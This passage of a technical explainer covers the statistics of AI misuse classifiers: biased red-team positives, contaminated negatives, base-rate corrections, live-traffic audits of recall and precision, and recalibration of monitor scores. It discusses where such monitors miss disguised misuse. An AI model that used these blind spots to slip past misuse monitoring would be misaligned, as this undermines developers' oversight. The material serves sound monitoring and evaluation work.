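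A small sample of real misuse avoids this problem. Earlier, the developer needed about 300,000 random labels to find 30 cases, of which about 27 should be blatant and three disguised. With three in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the disguised share runs from about 2% to 27%, so the weight for disguised examples could be from 0.03 to 0.33. Weighting is still an improvement, because the odds for disguised conversations were eight times too high without weights, and the weighted odds should be within a factor of about five of the correct value. The 30 cases must come from random traffic or from a sample with known selection probabilities. If they come only from conversations that an existing classifier flagged, they have the same bias as the incident reports.

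Real conversations differ in many ways at once, so the ratio is harder to estimate than it is with two patterns. The developer could train another classifier to distinguish red-team attacks from real misuse and use its odds to estimate the ratio for each example. With 30 real cases, that classifier could use only a few features, and it would have to avoid giving extreme weights. In the house-style example, the 100 red-team attacks without the style would each need a weight of about 20, and the other 1,900 would have weights near zero. The 2,000 positives would then provide about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of misuse that the red team left out.

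Hammoudeh and Lowd show that a classifier can sometimes learn even when the labelled positives have nothing in common with the real ones. Their method requires unlabelled data and known base rates for both the old and new populations, and harmless content must be the same in both. It first uses the labelled positives to identify old unlabelled examples that are probably harmless. It then compares those examples with new traffic and treats whatever is more common in the new traffic as evidence of misuse.

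At a base rate of one in 10,000, this could work for blatant misuse but not for disguised misuse. A million new conversations would include about 190 that look like blatant misuse, compared with 100 in a million harmless ones, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 90. About 10,009 of the new conversations would fit the disguised pattern, compared with 9,999 of the harmless ones. That difference of 10 would vary by about 140 by chance, so the developer would need about 800 million conversations of each kind to detect the extra misuse. At that scale, small changes in what harmless users do would probably affect the counts more than the misuse would.

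### A separate rate for each kind of misuse

Bekker and colleagues describe another way to use the assumption that selection depends on a few known features. They divide the data into groups within which every positive has the same chance of selection. The positives in each group are then selected completely at random, so the standard methods work within each group.

For the developer, this means treating blatant and disguised misuse as separate classes with separate base rates. The rate is 0.9 in 10,000 for blatant misuse and 0.1 in 10,000 for disguised. In the training sample they make up 4% and 16% of examples, and negatives make up 80%. The constants are

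blatant: ln[(0.04/0.8) × (0.9999/0.00009)] = 6.32,

disguised: ln[(0.16/0.8) × (0.9999/0.00001)] = 9.90.

Subtracting these constants instead of 7.82 gives the correct scores of 0.47 and 0.001. For conversations that could belong to either class, the developer adds the odds of each kind of misuse against harmless traffic. The method can use the red team's examples in any proportion, because each class has its own constant. If the mix of misuse changes later, the developer only has to change the constants.

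The approach works best for kinds of misuse that people can define in advance, such as the seven harm areas in Anthropic's threat report. However, estimating the rates takes a lot of labeling. Finding 30 disguised cases at a rate of 0.1 in 10,000 requires labeling about three million random examples. As Bekker and colleagues note, the number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of features that define them. Five yes-or-no features make 32 groups, which is more than the number of real misuse cases the developer has.

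Using a separate rate for each class removes only the part of the extra term that comes from class proportions. The red team's examples within each class still have to resemble real ones. For example, its fraud attempts might differ from real fraud as much as its whole collection differs from all misuse.

### Bounding the remaining bias

When the developer cannot estimate the extra term, it can assume a limit on its size. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, define Γ-biased sampling, in which an example's chance of selection is at most Γ times the average and at least the average divided by Γ. Applied to the positives alone, this means

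1/Γ ≤ p_red-team(x)/p_misuse(x) ≤ Γ.

The true odds then lie between the corrected odds divided by Γ and the corrected odds multiplied by Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no selection bias. The two-pattern example needs a Γ of 8. The table uses an assumed τ of one in 10,000, and its last column gives a miss the same weight as 100 false alarms.

| Raw score | Corrected score | Range if Γ = 2 | Range if Γ = 8 | Γ needed to change the decision |
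|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 to 0.007 | 0.0005 to 0.03 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.005 to 0.24 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.44 | 0.05 to 0.76 | 40 |
| 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.33 to 0.97 | 400 |

Even a large selection bias would not change the decision to flag conversations with a raw score of 0.999. At 0.99, a bias within the range of the two-pattern example could change it. Uncertainty about τ widens the probability ranges further. If τ could also be ten times higher or lower, the probability for a raw score of 0.999 with Γ = 8 could range from 0.005 to 0.97.

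The same limit applies to recall. If the classifier catches 90% of held-out red-team attacks and Γ is 2, it misses between 5% and 20% of real misuse. If Γ is 8, it could miss from about 1% to 80%.

Epidemiologists do similar calculations. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) uses a case-control study of sudden infant death in which the odds ratio for mothers' use of antibiotics in pregnancy was 1.42. A researcher who thinks selection inflated this figure by some factor can divide the estimate and its confidence limits by that factor. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) gives simple bounds for the effect of selection on a risk ratio, and researchers again choose the inputs from what they know about how people entered the study.

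The training data cannot give an upper limit for Γ, but comparing sources can give a lower limit. In the earlier example, disguised attacks make up 80% of the red team's examples and 1.2% of the detected incidents, a ratio of about 66. At least one of these shares must therefore differ from the true share by a factor of at least 8.1, the square root of 66. Assuming a Γ of 2 for both sources would be inconsistent with these data.

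The developer can combine weights and bounds. Sahoo and colleagues prefer a version of their model that doesn't limit selection by observed features and applies Γ only to selection those features don't explain. Similarly, the developer could use weights to correct the known mix of blatant and disguised attacks, then choose a smaller Γ for the differences within each pattern.

Sahoo and colleagues also train models for the worst case that Γ allows. The simplest form of their method, applied to the positives, gives the hardest examples a weight of Γ and the others 1/Γ. With a Γ of 8, the hardest ninth of the developer's positives would count eight times each and the rest an eighth each. This protects against real misuse consisting mostly of attacks that are hard to classify. The scores are calibrated for that pessimistic mix, so they suit a developer who wants robustness more than one who wants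 to count cases.

Sometimes the developer knows the direction of the bias but not its size. In the infant death study, researchers who believe that antibiotic use and infant death each made selection more likely, without reinforcing each other, can conclude that the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. A developer that is sure its red team over-represents disguised attacks can likewise treat 0.008 as an upper limit for the disguised pattern and 0.17 as a lower limit for the blatant one. A reviewer who needs at least a 10% chance of misuse before acting would then act on the blatant pattern and not on the disguised one, without needing a value for Γ.

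## When the negatives contain undetected misuse

The developer draws 8,000 conversations at random from traffic and labels them all harmless without reading them, although a sample of this size contains an average of 0.8 misuse conversations. Lancaster and Imbens (1996) study this design in *Case-control studies with contaminated controls*, where the comparison group comes from the whole population instead of only the negatives. Ecologists face the same problem because they know where people have seen a species but rarely where it is absent. Ward and colleagues (2009) called such records presence-only data.

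In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008), 348 of the 4,906 unlabelled protein records, or 7%, were positives. A contamination rate of one in 10,000 is much lower, but it is an average over all unread conversations. Among those with content x, the share that is misuse is P(misuse | x), which the classifier is supposed to estimate, so where that probability is 0.5, half the "negatives" are misuse.

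### Misuse counted twice

In the two-pattern example, 190 live conversations per million look like blatant misuse, and 90 of them are misuse. Suppose the positives are now a random draw from real misuse. The intercept correction assumes the positives represent the 90 and the negatives represent the other 100. But the unread negatives represent all 190, so the correction counts the 90 twice and gives a misuse probability of 90/(90 + 190) = 0.32 instead of 90/190 = 0.47.

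For any content x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(misuse | x) = τ × p_misuse(x) / p_traffic(x),

where p_traffic(x) is how common x is in all traffic. A classifier trained on positives against traffic learns this ratio multiplied by the sampling odds:

sample odds = [p_misuse(x) / p_traffic(x)] × [ȳ / (1 − ȳ)].

The live probability P is therefore the sample odds multiplied by τ(1 − ȳ)/ȳ, or divided by 2,500 in the running example. The standard correction divides the sample odds by almost the same number but treats the result as odds, so converting it to a probability gives about P/(1 + P).

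| True chance of misuse | Score after standard correction | Odds too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 100 |

The ranking stays the same, and a developer who flags conversations with scores above 0.01 can ignore the error, but one who suspends accounts for scores above 0.5 would never suspend anyone. The corrected scores also undercount misuse. In the two-pattern example, they add up to 71 cases per million conversations instead of 100.

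If the classifier has learned the sample odds accurately, the corrected odds equal the probability of misuse. A raw score of 0.999 then means a 40% chance of misuse instead of 29%. Raw scores above 0.9996 would imply a probability above 100% (0.9999 would imply 400%), so such a score means that the model is overconfident or that the assumed τ is too high.

With only 8,000 negatives, the size of the error depends on chance. There is a 45% chance that none of them is misuse, in which case the standard correction is right. But each negative represents 125 of every million live conversations, so a single case of misuse among them counts as 125 harmless conversations of that kind, more than the 100 per million that are actually misuse. Adding more unread traffic makes the error vary less but doesn't reduce the bias, because misuse makes up the same share of a larger sample.

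### A likelihood for contaminated controls

Reading the odds as a probability works for a flexible model with plenty of data, but it can fail for logistic regression because contamination changes the shape of the curve. Imbens and Lancaster (1993), the working paper version of the 1996 article, show that if the population follows a logistic model, a sample with contaminated controls does not. The sample log-odds equal 7.82 plus the logarithm of P, so they level off as P approaches 1, while a logistic model's log-odds keep rising in a straight line. Fitting a logistic model to such a sample can distort the weights as well as the intercept.

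Their remedy changes the likelihood. The model computes the live probability P in the usual way, and the training program converts it to

p = P / [P + τ(1 − ȳ)/ȳ] = P / (P + 0.0004),

which is the chance that a training example with this content came from the positives. The program puts p into the ordinary loss. In live use it leaves out the conversion and reports P. The method assumes that the positives are a random draw from misuse, that the other sample is a random draw from traffic, and that the model for P has the right form. To get absolute probabilities without relying on that form, the developer must also know τ.

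Without τ, these data still determine P(x)/τ, so the developer could learn that one conversation is 20 times as likely to be misuse as another. Ordinary case-control data determine only ratios of odds. In principle, a developer who trusts the logistic form can also work out τ from where the curve levels off, but almost no negatives have scores in that range, which is also a problem for Quan and colleagues' method. Ecologists dispute whether such estimates are reliable. *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, 2022) found in simulations that a popular method of this kind gave fragile results.

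They propose using "local knowledge" instead of a known overall rate. The developer could, for example, have reviewers read 100 conversations that fit the blatant pattern. If 47 are misuse, and the pattern accounts for 0.019% of traffic and 90% of misuse, then the overall misuse rate is τ = 0.47 × 0.00019/0.9, or about one in 10,000. This takes far fewer labels than the 300,000 needed for a direct count. But the 90% has to be estimated from real misuse, not from the red team's examples.

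### The case-background design

Spivack and Cheng (2016), in *Estimating Odds Ratios Under a Case-Background Design*, use a separate sample to estimate the base rate. They studied which liver cancer patients at a New York hospital received Sorafenib. They found 352 patients with a prescription in the hospital's records, but finding eligible patients without one could have meant reading several months of paper notes for each. They therefore combined three samples: the 352 cases, a "background" sample of 959 patients whose prescription status they did not need to know, and a "prevalence" sample of 137 patients for whom they used only that status. In the prevalence sample, 45.3% had a prescription.

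The method reconstructs the missing negatives by subtraction. In the running example, 2,000 positives at a base rate of one in 10,000 correspond to 20 million conversations. If 0.019% of background traffic fits the blatant pattern, 3,800 of those conversations fit it. Subtracting the 1,800 positives with that pattern leaves 2,000 harmless conversations, so the correct probability that a conversation with the pattern is misuse is 1,800/3,800, or about 0.47.

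For a logistic model with many features, the developer chooses the weights that maximise

[sum of log-odds over positives] − [n₁/(τn_b)] × [sum of −ln(1 − P) over background traffic],

where n₁ and n_b are the sizes of the two samples. Apart from scaling, this is the criterion that Steinberg and Cardell proposed in 1991 for a known τ. Spivack and Cheng use an estimated τ and include its uncertainty in the standard errors.

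Subtraction can go wrong in small samples. The developer's 8,000 conversations should contain about 1.5 that fit the blatant pattern. If they contain one, the estimated chance that a conversation fitting the pattern is misuse is 0.72, and if they contain two, it is 0.36. There is a 22% chance that they contain none, in which case subtraction gives −1,800 harmless conversations that fit the pattern. Imbens and Lancaster calculated how often this kind of failure leaves the Steinberg-Cardell method with no finite answer. In an example with one irrelevant yes-or-no feature and a base rate of 90%, the method had no finite answer 36% of the time with 50 examples in each sample and 12% of the time with 500. They recommend a method that also makes the model's average probability in the population match τ.

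The developer can avoid most of this trouble by sampling more traffic, since background conversations need no labels. A sample of 800,000 conversations should contain about 152 that fit the blatant pattern, with a chance error of about 8%. A large enough prevalence sample is harder to get. Spivack and Cheng found that a ratio of three cases to six background examples to one prevalence example worked well in simulations where 38% of the population were cases. For misuse at one in 10,000, the prevalence sample would have to be much larger than the sample of positives.

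All three samples must also represent the same population. When Spivack and Cheng shifted one group's share of a sample by 10% of its value, their 95% intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The red team's share of blatant attacks is too low by a factor of 4.5, so the developer can take little reassurance from that result.

### Positives found in the same traffic

Elkan and Noto have a simpler correction for a different design. Suppose a collection of 20 million conversations contains 2,000 cases of misuse, and investigators have found and labelled 500 of them. The developer trains a classifier to separate these 500 from everything else. If investigators were equally likely to find every case, then

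P(misuse | x) = P(labelled | x) / c,

where c is the share of misuse with a label, here 0.25. A conversation with a score of 0.1 therefore has a 40% chance of being misuse.

As with incident reports, the weak point is the assumption that all positives are equally likely to be labeled. *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration* offers a less restrictive assumption.

Estimating c is also difficult. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging the classifier's scores over held-out labelled positives. Their derivation assumes that a positive's content leaves no doubt about its class. This was nearly true in their artificial example, where 20 labelled positives gave an estimate of 0.193 for a true value of 0.2. In the two-pattern example, the average chance of misuse among real cases is only 0.43, so the method would estimate c as 0.11 instead of the true 0.25 and give blatant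 conversations a 111% chance of misuse. The developer would do better to divide the 500 labelled cases by an outside estimate of the total, which again requires τ.

Dividing by c does not work when the positives come from a separate source. In the developer's sample, a conversation with a 50% chance of misuse has a raw score of 0.9992. Dividing that by the highest possible score, 0.9996, gives near certainty. Elkan and Noto note that the base rate cannot be identified when the positives are sampled separately.

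### Reading suspicious negatives or filtering them out

The easiest remedy may be to read the negatives most likely to be misuse. A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01 would flag about 81 of the 8,000 negatives. If reviewers read those and remove only the real misuse, they eliminate 90% of the expected contamination. The classifier should not have been trained on the conversations it checks, because it may then have memorised their labels.

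Review matters even more for hard negatives. The classifier's precision is 0.9%, so if the developer takes, without review, 1,600 hard negatives from the conversations it flags, about 14 will be misuse.

Discarding every negative that an existing classifier flags, without reading any of them, removes the misuse but also removes the harmless conversations that most resemble it. If harmless conversations with content x survive the filter with probability k(x), the new classifier's corrected odds are too high by a factor of about 1/k(x). For example, if the filter removes four in five such conversations, the odds are about five times too high.

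A filter with a fixed threshold removes every negative that the old classifier flags. Suppose the old classifier flags everything that fits the blatant or disguised pattern. The new training set then has positives with these patterns but no negatives, so a flexible model can push the scores of all such conversations towards 1. Live traffic has 10,199 of these conversations per million, of which 100 are misuse. An analyst who added up the scores would count about 10,200 cases of misuse. A test set filtered the same way would not reveal the problem, because it would contain none of the harmless conversations that the new classifier gets wrong.

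Contamination makes the odds too low by a factor of 1/(1 − P), which is close to 1 unless misuse is likely. The error from filtering the negatives automatically has no such limit, so leaving them unread is usually safer. A developer who has already filtered can have people label a random sample of the flagged conversations, add the sample back, and apply the same log-odds correction as for hard negatives chosen by score.

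In ecology, *Do pseudo-absence selection strategies influence species distribution models and their predictions?* simulated a species in a real landscape and found that models performed better when their negatives were randomly chosen locations than when an intermediate model chose the negatives. This result supports random selection, but it does not measure how overconfident a misuse classifier would become if its negatives were filtered.

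Dropping ambiguous examples has a similar effect. For one of their datasets, Wu and Wei paired content with policy clauses and left out any clause that only a minority of annotators thought the content violated. This gives cleaner labels for comparing probes, but a classifier that uses such data is trained on fewer of the cases on which people disagree. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a training set that keeps a "Borderline" label alongside "Safe" and "Unsafe". A developer with such a set still has to decide which borderline cases count towards τ.

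### Harmless examples labelled as misuse

Positives can be mislabelled too. A red-team prompt may sound dangerous but contain no harmful request. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares human annotators' judgements with the original labels in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The two matched on 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% were labelled safe but judged harmful, and 12.3% were labelled harmful but judged safe. If half the prompts were originally labelled harmful, the annotators disagreed with about a quarter of those labels.

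Labels made for another purpose can be much less accurate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines datasets in which annotators preferred one of two responses and rejected the other. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified 87.2% of the rejected responses in one dataset, HH-RLHF, as safe. In another, PKU-SafeRLHF, it classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because annotators chose the safer response even when both were harmful. A developer who used rejected responses as positives and preferred ones as negatives would have many wrong labels in both classes.

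The damage from mislabelled positives depends on what they look like. Suppose 200 of the developer's 2,000 positives are harmless. If they resemble ordinary traffic, they cause two errors, neither of which matters much. The odds for real misuse come out about 10% too low, and ordinary conversations get a corrected score of about one in 100,000, which is too high.

Suppose instead that all 200 are harmless questions about famous cyberattacks, a topic that makes up 0.05% of harmless traffic. The topic is then 200 times as common among the positives as in harmless traffic, so these questions get a corrected score of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.01, the developer would flag about 500 of them per million conversations, five times the number of real misuse cases.

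The developer can fix this by having people read all 2,000 positives, which takes about 33 hours at one minute each. If they remove 200, leaving 1,800, the constant in the intercept correction changes from 7.82 to 7.72. When there are too many positives to read in full, *Robust and Efficient Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Case Pools* (Dai and Chen, 2026) proposes verifying a small subset. The method uses that subset to predict which remaining positives are genuine, then corrects for the bias from those predictions.

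## Checking and recalibrating the classifier on live traffic

Cleaner training labels improve the classifier, but measuring how many of its flags are correct and how much misuse it misses requires live traffic. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate the share of flags that are correct. Estimating how much misuse is missed takes far more, because the missed cases are scattered among millions of harmless conversations.

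### What developers publish

Flag rates are the easiest live figures to collect because they need no labels. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% flag rate in December 2025 from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on the scores. They compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the original Constitutional Classifiers. That comparison probably overstates how much the new design lowered the flag rate, since the original system, as rebuilt by Cunningham's group, flagged only 0.073% of production traffic.

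Cunningham and colleagues describe no intercept correction, and they do not need one to decide which queries to refuse. Correcting the intercept alone would not turn their scores into probabilities, because the final score for a suspicious query is a weighted average of two classifiers' log-odds. The probe's training loss also gives extra weight to the parts of an exchange where the probe's own score is highest.

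The paper also doesn't report what share of live misuse the system catches. Paid red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past it. That is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it is not an estimate of recall.

Other published recall figures come from test sets. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), a classifier that Anthropic developed with a US nuclear agency caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. Anthropic describes the test set as hundreds of synthetic prompts, both concerning and benign. If 300 of them were benign, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule. At a base rate of one in 10,000, precision could be as low as 1%.

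*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports precision in production for a different problem, in which the company MagicSchool uses language models to check its educational AI for failures such as risks to student safety. At first, only 0.6% of the flags were real failures. The company raised precision to 49% by running each check several times and keeping only unanimous failures, changing some of the models, and relaxing the grading criteria. The checks still caught every example in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but they may now miss more of the subtle ones.

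### Recall measured against another classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

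The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be very different from recall. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 cases of misuse, and the stronger classifier flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless conversations. About 1,000 of its 1,090 flags are then false. A second classifier that matches 78% of these flags matches about 850, which could include all 90 real cases or none.

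The figure for high-priority conversations is probably closer to true recall, because a larger share of those flags should be real. But it omits any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger model and shares its blind spots. If the reference classifier has the same blind spots, the comparison can't reveal them.

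The measure can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the reference classifier misses such a case and self-assessment catches it, the correct detection is counted as a false alarm.

A false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations, too many to review one by one. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping can help a lot. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 harmless conversations has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a security researcher may have 20 conversations that all look suspicious.

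### A ceiling on precision

A developer can limit the possible precision without labelling anything or correcting any scores. The share of all traffic that is both flagged and misuse equals precision times the flag rate. It also equals recall times τ. Therefore

precision = recall × τ / flag rate ≤ τ / flag rate,

because recall cannot exceed 1. In the same way, recall cannot exceed the flag rate divided by τ. The table applies both limits to a flag rate of 0.05%.

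| τ | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

These limits hold for any classifier, whether or not its scores are calibrated or its training positives resemble real misuse. But τ and the flag rate must measure the same kind of misuse in the same unit. Cunningham and colleagues' system is built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its flag rate is a share of queries, so τ must be the share of queries that are misuse of that kind. If that share is one in a million, at most 0.2% of the flags can be correct.

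If reviewers measure precision, the same inequality gives a lower bound on τ, which is precision times the flag rate. For example, if the classifier flags 0.05% of conversations and 20% of those are misuse, then misuse makes up at least one in 10,000 conversations, apart from sampling error.

### An audit of 10 million conversations

Suppose the developer in the running example raises the threshold until the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, or 5,000 of 10 million conversations. Reviewers label a random sample of 500 flagged conversations and find misuse in 100. The classifier has therefore caught about 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 840 to 1,190.

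At the assumed base rate, 10 million conversations contain 1,000 cases, so a count of 1,000 would mean that the classifier caught every one. That is hard to believe, and the developer more likely underestimated the base rate.

To look for missed cases, reviewers label a random 10,000 of the 9,995,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. By the 3/n rule, the rate of misuse among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 3,000 missed cases. Recall could then be as low as 25%, or 1,000 caught cases out of 4,000.

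More random labels raise this lower limit slowly. To show that recall is at least 90%, the developer has to rule out more than 111 missed cases, which takes about 270,000 labels with no positives. If there are 111 missed cases, a sample of that size would contain three on average, so it would probably fail to show that recall is at least 90%.

Reviewers can find some of the missed cases by checking conversations that score just below the new threshold. The original threshold flagged about 1% of traffic, or roughly 100,000 of these conversations. About 95,000 of them now fall between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the developer splits the 10,000 labels equally between this group and the rest.

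| Group | Conversations | Labels | Misuse found | Estimated misuse | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 840 to 1,190 |
| Between thresholds | 95,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 190 | 90 to 350 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 5,900 |

The old threshold caught 90% of held-out positives. If it also catches 90% of real misuse, the 1,190 cases in the first two groups are 90% of a total of about 1,320, and the new threshold's recall is 76%. Allowing for the limits on the middle group gives a range of about 67% to 83%, much narrower than 25% to 100%.

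This improvement depends on the 90% figure, which came from red-team attacks and incident reports. Without that figure, the last group could contain 5,900 missed cases, nearly twice the limit from the random sample, because the group received only half the labels. Sampling by score works well for misuse that scores just below the flagging threshold, but it does little to find a kind of misuse that the classifier scores as harmless, which a red team may also have overlooked. A second detector that makes different mistakes could help reviewers choose conversations from the last group, as long as every conversation keeps a known chance of selection.

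As in the earlier example of guided sampling, an unequal split would estimate the total more precisely. Giving the last group about 90% of the labels would lower the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases from about 520 to about 400. But the middle group would then yield only about two positives, too few for the recalibration described below.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested such splits on language models' answers to exam questions. The study grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.5 when the numbers were proportional to group size. Proportional allocation would work less well for the developer, because it would put only about 95 of the 10,000 labels in the middle group,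 where misuse is far more concentrated than in the rest.

Choi and colleagues' estimates remain valid even if the confidence scores are badly miscalibrated, because the scores only define the groups. However, the examples to label must be selected at random within each group. Otherwise, the developer could conclude from its 10,500 labels only that there are between 110 and nearly 10 million cases of misuse.

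Labelling mistakes matter most among the unflagged conversations. In the last group, each labelled conversation represents 1,980 others. If a reviewer wrongly marks one as misuse, the estimated number of missed cases rises by 1,980 and the estimated recall falls to about a third. Several people should therefore check every misuse label in that group.

Using a language model as the labeller may not save human effort, as the earlier attempt to subtract a labeller's known errors showed. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate a judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge saved labels on one set of exam questions, and none did on another. In one pairing, the judge was right 84% of the time, but using it required four times as many human labels as measuring accuracy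 directly. By their formula, if the misuse rate is one in 10,000, a judge with a recall of 0.9 saves labels only if its false positive rate is below about 0.8 in 10,000.

### Recalibrating the scores from the audit

The audit can also correct the scores themselves. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, proposes using a language model's verdict as a feature in a small logistic regression instead of accepting it as the answer. One reason is that the model doesn't know whether positives are rare or common in the population it is judging. The developer can do the same with the classifier's log-odds:

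live log-odds = a + b × (corrected log-odds).

This is the slope correction described for overconfident neural classifiers, but the developer fits it to labelled live traffic instead of held-out training examples.

Suppose the classifier is overconfident. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all 5,000 flagged conversations have corrected log-odds of 1 (a score of 0.73) and all 95,000 in the middle group have corrected log-odds of −8 (a score of 0.0003). The table compares the number of cases these scores predict with the audit's estimates.

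| | Flagged | Between thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Audit estimate | 1,000 | 190 |
| Corrected scores | 3,655 | 32 |
| New intercept only | 1,186 | 4 |
| New intercept and slope | 1,000 | 190 |

Changing only the intercept means fixing b at 1 and choosing a so that the predicted total matches the audit's 1,190, which gives a = −2.17. The total is now right, but the estimate for the middle group is worse than before, because adding a constant shifts both groups' estimates in the same direction.

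Fitting the slope as well gives b = 0.54 and a = −1.92, which matches both groups. A straight line can always fit two groups exactly, so the developer needs labels at a third score to check whether the relationship is straight.

Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a curve that is required only to never fall as the score rises. The developer divides the scores into bands, measures the share of misuse in each, and merges neighboring bands whose shares are in the wrong order. If equally large samples from four successive bands contain 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.3% and 5% misuse, the developer merges the middle two and gives both 0.35%.

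Each of the three methods needs more labels than the one before. If the slope is already right, 30 positives are enough to estimate the intercept with a standard error of about 18% in the odds. At 20% precision, the developer can find them by labelling 150 flags. Estimating the slope requires positives at two well-separated scores. The audit's 100 positives among the flags and ten in the middle group give a slope of 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.04.

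The monotone curve needs positives in each band. Finding 30 positives takes 150 labels among the flags, 15,000 in the middle band and more than two million in the last band. With fewer labels, the curve may assign a probability of zero to most of the traffic because reviewers found no misuse there. A developer can reasonably use the curve for high scores and a straight line for the rest, while treating the probabilities at the lowest scores as guesses.

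The methods also differ in which of the earlier premises they can do without.

| Problem | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong τ | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Log-odds too extreme | No | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Undetected misuse among the negatives | No | Partly | Repairs it |
| Wrong model shape | Total only | Partly | Average at each score |
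| Red team's mix differs from real misuse | Total only | Partly | Average at each score |

None of these methods can distinguish between conversations with the same score. If a blatant request and a disguised one both score 0.3, their scores will still be equal after recalibration, even if one is much more likely to be misuse.

Recalibration cannot repair a wrong ranking either. In one version of the two-pattern example, blatant conversations had a corrected score of 0.17 but a true probability of 0.47, while disguised ones had a score of 0.44 but a true probability of 0.09. A monotone curve would give both patterns 0.33. A logistic fit would have a negative slope, which is a sign that the classifier needs retraining or the regression needs another feature. If reviewers record which pattern each conversation fits, the developer can give each pattern its own intercept.

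When the chosen functional form may be wrong, the developer should weight each label by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that the fit matches live traffic rather than the audit sample. Holding out some labels to test the new scores is also worthwhile.

Recalibration can go out of date as users and attackers change, so the developer has to repeat the audit. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest responds when its estimate of violating content jumps. The system alerts a member of staff when the weekly change is large enough to detect reliably. Staff treat a sudden rise as suspect, because labelling errors tend to push the estimate of a rare category upwards. They relabel the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. If the labeller was at fault, they correct the estimates for the affected days.

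### Comparing classifiers at the same false alarm rate

A developer cannot fairly compare two classifiers' recall if one flags more traffic. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, point out that any monitor catches more by flagging more. They compared probes with the language models' own refusals on reworded prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Probes that read the model's activations just before it replied caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%.

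Part of that gain came from mislabeled refusals. The researchers identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, so they counted a reply that declined in other words as an answer. When a probe flagged the prompt behind such a reply, it appeared to catch something that the model had let through, even though the model had refused.

凤凰网 reports that in self-assessment, at a false positive rate of 1%, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Because the false positive rate was the same, the larger models cannot have reached higher recall just by flagging more harmless conversations.

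Classifiers with the same false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless traffic can have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues set their rebuild of the original system and a newer design to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the rebuild refused 0.073% of queries and the newer design refused 0.038%. In a separate comparison, a probe and two larger classifiers had the same WildChat refusal rate, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Developers should therefore match false-alarm rates on the kind of traffic the classifiers will score.

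On live traffic it is easier to match flag rates, which can be measured without labels. By the formula for precision, if two classifiers have the same flag rate on the same traffic, the ratio of their precisions equals the ratio of their recalls. The developer can therefore compare their precisions to find out which one catches more misuse, without knowing τ or how much misuse both of them miss.

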